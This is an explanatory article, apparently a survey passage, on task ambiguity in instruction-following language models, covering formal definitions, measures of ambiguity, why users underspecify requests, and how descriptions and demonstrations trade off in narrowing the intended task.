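# Task ambiguity in instruction-following language models

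## What task ambiguity is

Task ambiguity occurs when more than one task fits everything a user has told or shown a language model. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy reading tennis articles. The statement may be true and clearly worded, but it fits both someone who follows the competitive circuit and someone who wants to improve their own serve, and a recommender that suits one will disappoint the other. A few sample articles about tennis may not resolve the ambiguity, since they can leave open whether the user would welcome tennis-themed satire.

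### Prompts, demonstrations and tasks

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. The text a user supplies is the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, divides prompts into components. The core component is the instruction, such as "Tell me five good books to read." A prompt may also include additional information, such as the sender's name for an email the user wants drafted, and demonstrations, which pair an input with the desired output. Sometimes a demonstration is the only indication of the task. If a prompt consists of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", the model should translate "morning" into Spanish.

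In-context learning means inferring a task from the prompt alone, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared prompts with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the simple task of removing stray symbols from a word, adding a task description improved the model's performance, and adding examples improved it further. Instructions and demonstrations both give evidence about the task, and in principle either can supply information the other leaves out.

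*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) recounts that the original GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples but could not follow arbitrary instructions. Developers closed that gap with instruction tuning, in which they take a model already trained on general text and train it further on many pairs of instructions and responses, often with human feedback as well. The pairs cover tasks such as translation, question answering and arithmetic. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports that a 137-billion-parameter model, tuned on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without any demonstrations. People can now tell a machine what they want by typing a sentence instead of labeling a dataset, but the sentence may convey much less.

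"Task" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. Li and colleagues use it for any function $f: x \mapsto y$ from inputs to outputs. In a recommender, $x$ is a website and $y$ is a score for how much the user would like it. Two users, Pat and Avery, like different things, so recommending websites to each of them is a separate task within the domain of content recommendation. In the later conference version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) make this explicit by calling a task a "context- and user-dependent function".

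With tasks defined this way, ambiguity is easy to write down. Let $s$ be the task specification, meaning everything the user supplies: instructions, demonstrations, answers to questions. The candidate tasks are the functions that fit it,

$$F(s) = \{\, f : f \text{ is consistent with } s \,\},$$

and for demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ consistency means that $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every $i$. The specification is ambiguous when $F(s)$ contains more than one function, in other words when two candidates fit everything so far and still disagree about some input. For the tennis reader, a match report and a lesson on the second serve would be two such inputs. This is the definition that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave in words: more than one task is consistent with the instructions or labelled examples.

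Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every prompt ambiguous, because one can always invent a strange function that fits everything the user has said so far and gives wrong outputs later. In practice, ambiguity matters to the extent that the rival functions are plausible and their outputs differ. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) represents plausibility with probabilities. It treats the user's goal as a hidden variable $\Theta$ and calls a query $Q$ under-specified when $\Pr(\Theta \mid Q)$ does not put all its weight on a single goal. ("Underspecification" is the more common term in work on chatbots and means much the same thing as ambiguity.) The paper also grades queries by consequence. A query is critically under-specified if a good answer is difficult without the missing facts, and only slightly under-specified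 if a good answer is possible anyway.

### Other reasons for a wrong output

Models also fail for reasons that have little to do with task ambiguity, and those failures need different fixes.

Sometimes the task is clear but the input is ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues give the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". If a user asks whom "her" refers to, the question is clear, but the sentence does not contain the answer. Rewording the instruction would not help, but another fact about the nurse or the doctor might.

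A user can also give a clear instruction for the wrong task. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, people described which email addresses a program should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later judged "user@domain.edu" to be acceptable. No function that follows the written rule accepts that address, so the participant's intended task was not in the set of candidates. When an instruction is ambiguous, the set includes the intended task along with others. A model that chose perfectly among the candidates would still have failed this participant, and nothing in the rule indicated a problem.

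The border between these two problems is not always sharp. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) compares AI assistants to the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants the broom to clean a room, and it hauls buckets of water until the room floods. The paper describes the broom as faithfully executing its instructions. One could equally call the instructions ambiguous, since Mickey apparently never specified when to stop, and stopping and flooding the room would both fit what he did specify. Which description is right depends on how literally one reads his instructions.

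Finally, a model may identify the intended task but be unable to do it. If it still fails when given the complete instruction, ambiguity was not the cause. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) scores whether models identify the right task separately from whether they can carry it out. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting while part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's real task.) End-to-end scores mix the two when simulated or real users give incomplete instructions. When users gave underspecified instructions, current models identified the correct task only 22 to 32% of the time on average.

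A model can be good at a task but still fail to work out which task the user meant. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write cited reports. Two compact models trained for this work, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, outperformed GPT-5.4 with tools on complete queries, but they appeared to depend more on users spelling everything out. When the researchers removed or obscured details in the queries, the reports covered less of what the user needed, but the precision of their citations did not change significantly, so the agents seem to have done sound research on a slightly different question.

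### Where the term comes from

The phrase "task ambiguity" predates its use for chatbots. In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) studied few-shot learning, in which a system first practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. They pointed out that, however much the system practises, those examples may not contain enough information to identify the new task. In one test, the system practised on photographs of faces, in tasks where two attributes defined the positive class. It then saw five positive examples that shared three attributes, and five negative ones. Any two of the three attributes explained the labels, so three different classifiers were equally correct. The standard method settled on one of them each time. The new method sampled several classifiers, some of which relied on hats while others ignored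 them. On average it covered 1.94 of the three possibilities, with an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 89.0% for the standard method.

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), by Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, extended the term to large models that developers adapt with small amounts of data. In this setting, a task is ambiguous when the training data don't determine the intended behaviour for every possible input. Suppose a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles. It may have learned to classify by colour or by shape, and the data don't establish how it should classify a blue square. The researchers let the models choose which further examples a person should label, on the theory that a good learner would choose the blue squares.

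Tamkin, Handa and colleagues later applied the idea to language models and tested it with AmbiBench, a set of six deliberately ambiguous classification tasks. Language models take their task from instructions as well as examples, so an incomplete description is another source of ambiguity. Li and colleagues then studied personal preferences by having models question users about them. Preferences are especially hard to infer because general training can teach a model what tennis fans tend to like, but not what a particular fan likes.

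### Why users leave things out

Incomplete requests are common. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classed more than 23% as critically under-specified. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and they did not know why. The figure is rough because a language model classified the queries and nobody asked the users what they had meant. It may well underestimate the rate among the general public, because many OpenAssistant users have experience with prompting.

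Part of the explanation is that writing full instructions takes effort. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which hired annotators, asked to reproduce fully specified instructions through a chat interface, conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. They presumably had enough information about the task but still left details out.

Leaving details out can be quite sensible. Li and colleagues describe a good way of specifying tasks as one that minimises, on average over users,

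$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(f, \hat{f}(s)).$$

Here $C(s)$ is the effort of producing the specification, for instance the number of words typed. $A$ is the distance between the user's own function $f$ and the function $\hat{f}(s)$ that the model ends up with, for instance the average gap between their scores for the same articles. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. A more complete specification reduces $A$, but beyond some point the effort of adding another sentence outweighs the improvement. Herlihy and colleagues therefore call users "unable or rationally unwilling" to state everything. Someone with a one-off request has even less reason to write a long prompt, because they can correct a poor first answer.

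Jo and colleagues are less charitable about the same behaviour. They write that people prefer quick action with immediate feedback over planning, and that because assistants sound fluent, users often assume the model can work out missing goals unaided. The usual interface, a single text box, encourages this behaviour.

Even carefully written prompts leave gaps. Developers who build products on language models write prompts that can run to thousands of words, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) argues that underspecification hurts developers more than ordinary users, because one prompt must cover many situations. In its example, the developer of a travel assistant has specified the job, the tone and a ban on transactions, and has told the model to clarify ambiguity, but has not said whether it should warn about the weather or remind travellers about visas. Edge cases like these are hard to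 list in advance because the writer has to imagine inputs that have not yet turned up. Email addresses look simple, but they raise questions about length, subdomains and special characters that few people have considered.

Users know other requirements but find them hard to put into words. According to Li and colleagues, a user has to identify which features of an output matter, weigh them against one another, and predict how they will interact. For example, a reader may like both short articles and current events but not know how to express how much of one they would give up for the other. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) compare the user to a manager delegating work, who must first formulate clear goals and break them into tasks that other people can understand. Someone doing their own work can manage with a vaguer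 idea of the goal.

People do not always know what they want, and the participant who forgot about .edu addresses is a mild case. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that helped them define grading criteria. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift". The study was small and qualitative, but it raises a question about the definition of ambiguity, which assumes that one of the candidate tasks is the intended one. Jo and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that machine-learning research treats intent as hidden but stable, when users often form it during the interaction. If so, several tasks can fit a prompt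 before the user has settled on one. For example, someone who took up tennis last week may need to read a few match reports and a few serving tips before they can say which they wanted.

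## How one description leaves several tasks open

A programmer's request for a function that searches a list is ambiguous if the programmer would reject some of the programs that fit it. Counting the programs that fit does not show whether the request is ambiguous, because the programmer would accept many different ones. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this definition.

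### Solutions that fit and solutions the user would accept

Let $R$ be the requirements that a request states, and let $H$ be the set of all solutions that meet them. Let $H^*$ be the set of solutions the user would accept. The request is ambiguous when $H$ properly contains $H^*$:

$$H \supset H^*.$$

In other words, every acceptable solution meets the stated requirements, but some solutions meet them and are still unacceptable.

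The paper illustrates this with the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list" and four Python programs that a language model produced for it. The first returns true if the item is in the list and false if it isn't. The second returns the item's position, or an empty value if the item is missing. The third also returns the position but stops with an error if the item is missing, and the fourth returns the positions of every copy of the item. All four search for an item in a list, so all four belong to $H$. A programmer who wants to replace the item needs its position, so the true-or-false program is outside $H^*$ for that programmer. Someone checking whether a name is on a guest list might be happy with any of them.

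Kobalczyk and colleagues separate objective requirements from subjective preferences. They write the user's preference for a solution $h$, given a request $S$, as a product:

$$p^*(h \mid S) = \mathbb{1}\{h \text{ meets } R\} \cdot \tilde{p}^*(h \mid R, C).$$

The first factor is 1 if $h$ meets the stated requirements and 0 if it does not, and everyone who checks should get the same answer. The second factor describes how much the user likes $h$, given the requirements and any other context $C$ in the request, and it can differ between two users who typed the same words. For example, everyone should agree on whether a program searches a list, but whether it should return a position or a true-or-false answer depends on the user.

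The boundary is mostly between what the user has said and what the user has not said yet, so it moves as the user says more. Once the programmer has answered "a position, please", returning a position is a stated requirement, and the true-or-false program drops out of $H$.

It also works better for code than for prose, because running a program shows whether it returns a position, but no test shows whether an email is "friendly". If two careful people disagree about that, there is no agreed set $H$. The paper's experiments avoid this difficulty because they use short programs with test cases and a game of guessing an animal.

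Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the request, and Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish it from a model's uncertainty. A model may produce a different program each time because the problem is hard. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved about 70% of the simple problems in their first coding benchmark and about 35% of the competition problems in their second, but the lower score is not evidence that the competition problems were vaguer. One of the four list-searching programs, as printed, uses a variable called "target" that it never defines, so it would crash, and a more detailed request would not have fixed the error. Conversely, a model that has learned to interpret a request in one way may return the same program every time, even though the request is ambiguous.

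### One-off requests and standing instructions

The previous section defined ambiguity in terms of tasks, which are functions from inputs to outputs, whereas this definition concerns solutions to a single request. The two definitions can be reconciled by considering how often the user will rely on the answer.

A one-off request has a single input, $x_0$. Each candidate task $f$ gives one output for it, so the solutions that fit are

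$$H = \{\, f(x_0) : f \in F(s) \,\}.$$

Two tasks that agree on $x_0$ give the same solution, so the difference between them does no harm on that occasion. With a standing instruction, such as telling a recommender what to send every morning, the solution is the whole function. Then $H$ is the set of candidate tasks $F(s)$, and $H^*$ contains the functions the user would be content with. A standing instruction can therefore be ambiguous even if every output so far has been right. For example, the programmer asks for the search function once but will run it on many lists. A program that returns an empty value for a missing item and one that stops with an error behave identically on every list that contains the item, so the programmer may not find out which one they have until much later.

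The tennis reader from the previous section also gives a standing instruction. Suppose a recommender knows only that the reader enjoys tennis articles, and that four tasks are plausible. The data are fictional.

| Article | A: professional news | B: playing advice | C: all tennis writing | D: all but satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | send | skip | send | send |
| Ranking analysis | send | skip | send | send |
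| Serve lesson | skip | send | send | send |
| Racquet review | skip | send | send | send |
| Satire | skip | skip | send | skip |

All four tasks fit what the reader said, but they don't all match on any article, so the recommender cannot put off the choice by starting with a safe one. Some choices matter much more than others. Tasks A and B differ on everything except the satire, while C and D differ only on the satire. If satire makes up one tennis article in several hundred, a reader who wants D might never notice that the recommender is following C. Whether C then belongs to $H^*$ depends on how forgiving the reader is, but the definition doesn't allow for a solution slightly worse than the one the reader wanted.

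### Why the definition needs a measure of degree

This definition, like the one in terms of tasks, makes nearly every request ambiguous if taken strictly. Even if the programmer asks for a position and says how to handle repeated and missing items, a program that takes an hour to finish would meet the stated requirements, and nobody would accept it. The careful specification is much better than the original eleven-word request, but both count as ambiguous.

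A model also cannot apply this definition, because it has no access to $H^*$. In their coding experiments, Kobalczyk and colleagues used the benchmarks' hidden tests to represent what the user would accept. A deployed assistant has no hidden tests, and the paper leaves open how a model should detect that a request is ambiguous.

A model has the prompt and a rough idea of what people who write such prompts usually want. A measure based on probabilities can use both, and it can give the hour-long program a weight close to zero. It can also show whether an ambiguous request has one dominant interpretation that the assistant could infer. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that the decision to ask a user for clarification depends partly on this.

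Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, define a measure of this kind. They model text as the product of two steps, in which a hidden task $\theta$ comes first and the words then depend on it. After "Albert Einstein was", the continuations "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all plausible. If the hidden task is to name someone's profession, "a physicist" becomes by far the most likely. Given a prompt $x$, each task has a probability $q(\theta \mid x)$. Let $\theta_x$ be the task with the highest probability. The ambiguity of the prompt is the probability left over for all the others:

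$$\mathcal{A}(x) = 1 - q(\theta_x \mid x).$$

Ambiguity is 0 if one task has all the probability, and 0.75 if four tasks are equally likely.

To continue the fictional example, suppose that of every 100 people who say they enjoy tennis articles, 60 want professional news, 20 want playing advice, 10 want all tennis writing and 10 want all but satire. Professional news is the most probable task, at 0.6, so ambiguity is 0.4. This is also the error rate of a recommender that always assumes professional news.

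#### What added context does

Jiao and colleagues prove that added context reduces ambiguity on average, or at least does not increase it. If $x_1$ is the original prompt and $x_2$ is whatever comes next, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_2}\big[\mathcal{A}(x_1 \text{ followed by } x_2)\big] \le \mathcal{A}(x_1).$$

Suppose some of the 100 tennis readers add that they play at weekends: 12 of the 60 who want professional news, 18 of the 20 who want playing advice, and half of the remaining 20. Among the 40 people who mention playing, playing advice is now the leading task, but only 18 want it, so ambiguity rises from 0.4 to $1 - 18/40 = 0.55$. Among the 60 who do not mention playing, 48 want professional news, so ambiguity falls to 0.2. The recommender now has the wrong task for 22 people in the first group and 12 in the second, a total of 34 instead of 40.

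The general proof follows the same logic. A recommender that keeps its original guess despite the addition is wrong as often as before, and switching to the leading task in each group cannot make it wrong more often. An individual addition can still make a wrong guess more likely, as the remark about playing did. Jiao and colleagues rule this out when the leading task stays the same and the new words are at least as likely under that task as under any other. The remark meets neither condition, because it makes playing advice the leading task and is much more common among people who want that advice.

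The guarantee also assumes correct probabilities, but a real model has only estimates, which can be poor. In the animal-guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini asked less useful questions when they weighted the possible animals by the model's own probabilities than when they treated all the animals as equally likely.

#### What the measure leaves out

The leading task may not be the user's task. In the group that did not mention playing, ambiguity is only 0.2, but two people still want playing advice, and the recommender will send them match reports with some confidence. A low score means only that most people who wrote those words want the same thing.

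Jiao and colleagues also show that the probability a trained model gives to a response differs from what it would be under the leading task alone by at most $\mathcal{A}(x)$ plus an error from training. Demonstrations can shrink $\mathcal{A}(x)$ if each one is clear enough to outweigh the imbalance between the tasks' starting probabilities. The training term contains the vocabulary size raised to a power greater than the length of the text, so the full bound is far too loose to predict anything about a real model. The results about ambiguity itself do not depend on the training term.

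The measure also treats all wrong tasks alike. Ambiguity would be 0.5 if readers were split evenly between professional news and playing advice, or between all tennis writing and all tennis writing except satire. But a wrong guess would affect four articles in the table in the first case and only one in the second. Li and colleagues' cost formula captures this difference because it includes the distance between the intended and inferred functions.

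It can even change which task a recommender should choose. Among the 40 people who mention playing, a recommender that follows the leading task, playing advice, misjudges an average of 1.8 of the five articles per person. One that sends everything except the satire misjudges an average of 1.6, although only 5 of the 40 people have that task.

The score also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. If the 60 people who want professional news turn out to be 30 who follow the men's tour and 30 who follow the women's, the most probable task has a probability of only 0.3 and ambiguity rises to 0.7. This seems to conflict with another result in the paper, that a larger set of tasks gives lower ambiguity. The proof keeps every existing task's probability fixed as new tasks are added, so the highest probability can't fall. In practice, thinking of a new task usually lowers the probabilities of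 the old ones.

Entropy is a common alternative, and it takes account of how the remaining probability is spread. It is the average of $-\log q(\theta \mid x)$ over the tasks. For the original 100 tennis readers it is 1.57 bits. If the 40 people outside the majority all wanted playing advice, it would be 0.97 bits, while $\mathcal{A}$ would be 0.4 in both cases. The two measures cannot drift arbitrarily far apart. Jiao and colleagues prove that

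$$\mathcal{A}(x) \le 1 - e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the entropy computed with natural logarithms, so a prompt with very low entropy must also have very low ambiguity. When all the tasks are equally likely, the two sides are equal.

### What a description is worth in demonstrations

Saying that one enjoys tennis articles makes some tasks much more likely but does not determine which one is meant. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat every description as a prior, a probability distribution over tasks that a learner starts with before it sees any demonstrations.

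A description has two properties in this account. Its specificity, $c$, reflects how little uncertainty it leaves, assuming it is about the right task. An instruction to write like an accountant settles little about a report, while a list of every step to follow settles most of it. Its reliability, $p$, is the probability that it is about the right task at all. An instruction may be out of date, or somebody may have copied it from another project. If $Q_0$ is the distribution of tasks without any description and $Q_{\text{desc}}$ is the distribution when the description is relevant, the learner's prior is

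$$p\,Q_{\text{desc}} + (1-p)\,Q_0.$$

A description with low specificity leaves many candidate tasks besides the intended one. A description with low reliability, like the written rule that excluded .edu addresses, may point only to tasks other than the intended one.

Nguyen and colleagues derive exact results for a simple setting, linear regression. A task is a list of $d$ hidden numbers, for example the weights a reader puts on an article's length, date and technical detail. An input is also a list of $d$ numbers, drawn at random, and the output is the weighted sum plus noise with variance 1. Without a description, each hidden number has variance $\tau_0^2$. A relevant description supplies a guess for every hidden number, and the true values vary around these guesses with variance $\tau^2$. The description's specificity is $c = 1/\tau^2$. They measure its value by the number of extra demonstrations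 a learner without it would need in order to predict equally well. The learner is Bayes-optimal, meaning it makes the best possible use of the information it has.

#### A reliable description

Suppose the description is certainly relevant ($p = 1$), and the learner would otherwise know almost nothing about the task ($\tau_0$ is very large). With the description alone, the expected squared error is $d/c$, because each of the $d$ hidden numbers contributes $1/c$. With $t$ demonstrations alone, it is $d/(t-d-1)$. The two are equal when

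$$t = c + d + 1.$$

The $c$ is as expected, since each demonstration adds about one unit of precision. The extra $d + 1$ arises because random inputs test some combinations of the hidden numbers better than others, which makes demonstrations slightly inefficient for learning all of them. With $d = 5$, $c = 100$ and a baseline variance of 10, the description is worth 106 demonstrations, almost exactly what the formula gives. With $c = 1$ it is worth 5.9, while the formula gives 7, because its advantage over the baseline is then smaller. Demonstrations gradually make a complete description less valuable. The one worth 106 at the start is worth 103 after 100 demonstrations.

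Descriptions are rarely complete, and the results for partial ones bear more directly on task ambiguity. A description that is just as precise as before ($c = 100$) but covers only four of the five hidden numbers is worth 4.6 demonstrations instead of 106. One that covers three is worth 3.2. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the numbers the description omits, and describing the others more precisely does not reduce that error.

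A partial description is more useful than these figures can suggest. Covering four numbers out of five still removes about four-fifths of the error. A handful of demonstrations removes about as much, because the first few are very informative when the learner knows nothing. Later demonstrations can fill in what the description leaves out, and the precise part of the description then becomes useful. The description that covers three numbers is worth 44 demonstrations to a learner that already has 100.

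#### A description that may be about the wrong task

If the description may be irrelevant, a learner without demonstrations has no way to tell. Its best strategy is to hedge by multiplying the description's guesses by $p$. The expected error is then

$$(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2\,d + p^2\,\tau^2\,d.$$

A more specific description shrinks the second term but not the first. When the baseline is vague, the error after $t < d$ demonstrations is about $(d-t)\,\tau_0^2$, which equals the first term when $t = p^2 d$. So before any demonstrations are given, the description can replace at most about $p^2 d$ of them, however detailed it is.

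With $d = 5$ and $p = 0.9$, this limit is about 4. It is somewhat higher if the baseline is less vague, such as 4.7 at a baseline variance of 10. At that variance, raising the specificity from 1 to 100 increases the value of a reliable description from 5.9 demonstrations to 106, but that of the unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7. A one-in-ten chance that the description is irrelevant therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the added detail. Part of the loss occurs because the learner doesn't know when the description is relevant and has to hedge. If it did know, the limit would be $pd$, or 4.5, instead of $p^2 d$.

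Demonstrations change this because they show whether the description fits. After 100 demonstrations, the unreliable description is worth 83.5 more demonstrations. A fully reliable but vague description also starts out worth about 4.7 demonstrations, but after 100 it is worth only 0.45. Demonstrations therefore make the dubious description more useful, but not the vague one. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly suggest giving demonstrations along with any instruction that might be wrong.

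It is hard to say how much of this carries over to ordinary prompts. For other distributions with finite variances, the error with an unreliable description still cannot fall below a fraction $1 - p$ of the error without one, but the formulas $c + d + 1$ and $p^2 d$ are specific to this regression problem. The model also represents a relevant description as a single bell curve around one best guess. That suits an instruction that is roughly right, but not the tennis reader, who probably wants either news or advice. A bell curve would be centred somewhere between the two, which few readers want. The paper suggests mixtures of several curves for such cases but does not work them out.

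### How well language models use descriptions

Nguyen and colleagues first trained small neural networks from scratch on the regression tasks. These came close to the optimum. At $c = 10$ with fully reliable descriptions, a description was worth 14.3 demonstrations, compared with 16.1 for the optimal predictor. However, training determined how much the networks relied on descriptions. Networks trained with one irrelevant description in ten still gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 when every description in the test was relevant, so they gained only 60% of the possible value.

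Ready-made language models have had no such training, so their prompts have to specify how precise and how reliable the description is. The researchers tested this by listing a few numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asking the model to guess the next one. A description adds that the distribution's mean itself came from a normal distribution, for example one with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. This description locates the mean as precisely as 36 listed numbers would, because $60^2/10^2 = 36$. The table shows how many listed numbers, or demonstrations, the description was worth to each model, as the median over prompts with one, two and four numbers. In the last two columns, the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. "Reasoning" means that the model could write out intermediate steps before it answered.

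| Predictor | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, with reasoning | 10% chance of error, no reasoning | 10% chance of error, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | – | – |
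| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 28 | – | 3.2 |

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the available value from the reliable description. With reasoning, three models matched the optimal predictor. Qwen3.5 9B was nearly as accurate, but the description's worth in demonstrations is undefined for this model, because without a description its error stopped falling after about 32 numbers and stayed higher than with one. The same problem affected gpt-oss-20b, which also made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies when it had a description.

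Reasoning seems to have made the difference. For the open-weight models, the two runs also differed in software or settings, but the two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 differed only in whether reasoning was on, and they show the same gap.

A model might do well here by relying on every description regardless of its stated precision, since the precise ones are also more accurate. To check, the researchers kept the same accurate descriptions but stated a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. An optimal predictor should then rely on the descriptions less, and their worth to it falls to 13.7. Their worth to the three models that had matched the optimum fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated precision.

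The results for unreliable descriptions are perhaps more impressive. A predictor that gave the description a fixed 90% weight would gain almost nothing from it (0.3 demonstrations). With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better because they relied less on the description when the listed numbers contradicted it.

This depended on whether the prompt said what would be true if the description was wrong. In one version, the prompt gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong and added only that the mean would then be "unknown". No model came close to the researchers' reference answer in more than 24% of its replies. When the prompt said instead that the mean could then be any whole number from 100 to 999 with equal probability, the share of close replies rose from 10% to 90% for GPT-6 Sol and from 15% to 98% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models may not have been at fault in the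 first version, because the prompt itself was ambiguous. The reference answer rested on an assumption about the word "unknown" that the prompt did not contain, and other assumptions would have given other answers.

Informal wording caused similar trouble. When the description gave the mean as a value "give or take" some amount, Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated the value and ignored the listed numbers in 71% of the replies in which it reasoned. With a plus-or-minus sign, it did so in 91%. Again, neither wording strictly specifies how the amount should enter the calculation.

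An experiment with notes written in words is closer to the ambiguity that users create. Each message in it has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. A hidden rule specifies whether each of two properties must be present or absent, and a message goes to folder A only if it meets both requirements. There are 60 possible rules. A broad note names one of the two properties, which leaves 20 possible rules. A specific note states one requirement in full and names the other property, which leaves 2.

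The broad note eliminates two-thirds of the candidate tasks but doesn't improve predictions on its own. Every rule sends a quarter of all messages to folder A, and a quarter of the 20 remaining rules send any given message there, so the best prediction is the same with or without the note. With two sorted messages as demonstrations, the broad note is as useful as 1.4 more demonstrations. The specific note is as useful as 3.7 demonstrations on its own and 11.4 once there are two sorted messages, but it still leaves some messages undecided. If it says that a message must request a payment and that the other property is travel, both remaining rules send messages without a payment request to folder B, but they disagree about every message that requests a payment.

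With reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol came close to these values. When they were given two sorted messages, the specific note was worth 9.9 demonstrations to Claude Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol learned so slowly from sorted messages that it would have needed many of them to match the note. This inflated the note's value to 13.5 demonstrations, more than its value to the optimal predictor. The model's error with the note was 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the optimal predictor.

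The prompts in this experiment also described the whole family of 60 rules and gave each rule equal probability. The models had to work out which rules were compatible with a note, which is easier than coming up with the candidate tasks. Someone who tells a recommender that they enjoy tennis articles does not supply a list of everything they might have meant.

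## Why a few examples often do not settle the task

The tennis reader could show the recommender some articles instead of describing them. Whether this helps depends on the articles, because an example rules out a task only if that task would have given a different output. Suppose the reader marks three match reports as articles they liked. In the fictional table in the previous section, task B (playing advice) excludes match reports, so the first one rules B out. The other two rule out no other tasks, and neither would a hundred more match reports, because professional news (A), all tennis writing (C) and everything but satire (D) all include them. A serve lesson would distinguish A from C and D, and only a satirical article would distinguish C from D.

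Examples can be correct and still fail to distinguish one task from another. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), a study of in-context learning, includes English-to-French translation prompts with words such as "menu", which exist in both languages. Translating "menu" as "menu" is correct, but the pair fits the task of copying the word equally well.

### How often random examples leave a rival task

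Suppose a user wants the output to depend on one feature of the input, and an unwanted feature leads to the same output on a share $r$ of all inputs. A random example then has probability $r$ of fitting both features. If the user picks $n$ examples independently, the probability that every one of them fits both is

$$r^n.$$

| Share of inputs on which the features agree | 3 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples |
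|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1.2% | <0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 82% |

At $r = 0.95$, both features still fit after ten examples 60% of the time, and after twenty examples 36% of the time. It takes 59 examples to bring the chance below 5%. The bottom row describes tasks C and D if one tennis article in 500 is satire. There may also be more than one unwanted feature. If twenty of them each agree with the wanted one on 95% of inputs, an average of about seven will still fit after twenty examples.

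The rival features that are hardest to rule out also do the least harm, because they rarely disagree with the intended one. A feature that agrees with it on 95% of inputs causes errors on only 5% of them. With ten random examples, the rival that causes the most errors on average is one that disagrees with the intended task on one input in eleven. It still fits all ten examples 39% of the time, and it then causes errors on 9% of inputs. A model that followed this rival whenever it fit the examples would make errors on only 3.5% of inputs on average.

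A few examples are enough only if later inputs resemble them, and Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which they do not. An employee shows a language model two commands that create storage "buckets" on Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing platform. By chance, both buckets are for people with Japanese names, and both commands place the bucket in a region in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The two examples fit both a rule that uses the same region for everyone and a rule that chooses the region based on the person's name. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another. It chose another far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example with a name of a given national origin, it was nearly perfect on other names of that origin.

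Adding more Japanese names would not have helped the employee. People often take their examples from whatever is at hand, and in such a batch the two features may agree every time, even if they agree much less often in later use. The formula then gives $1^n$, which is 1 for any number of examples.

### The size principle

Examples can rule out some tasks. They can also make one of the remaining tasks more likely than another, depending on how the user chose them.

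Psychologists who study concept learning have a name for this, the size principle. Suppose a person learns a category from positive examples only, and whoever supplies the examples draws them at random from the category. If $h$ is a possible category and $|h|$ is the number of things in it, the probability of $n$ particular examples is

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if all of them belong to $h$, and 0 otherwise. Smaller categories make the examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with $n$.

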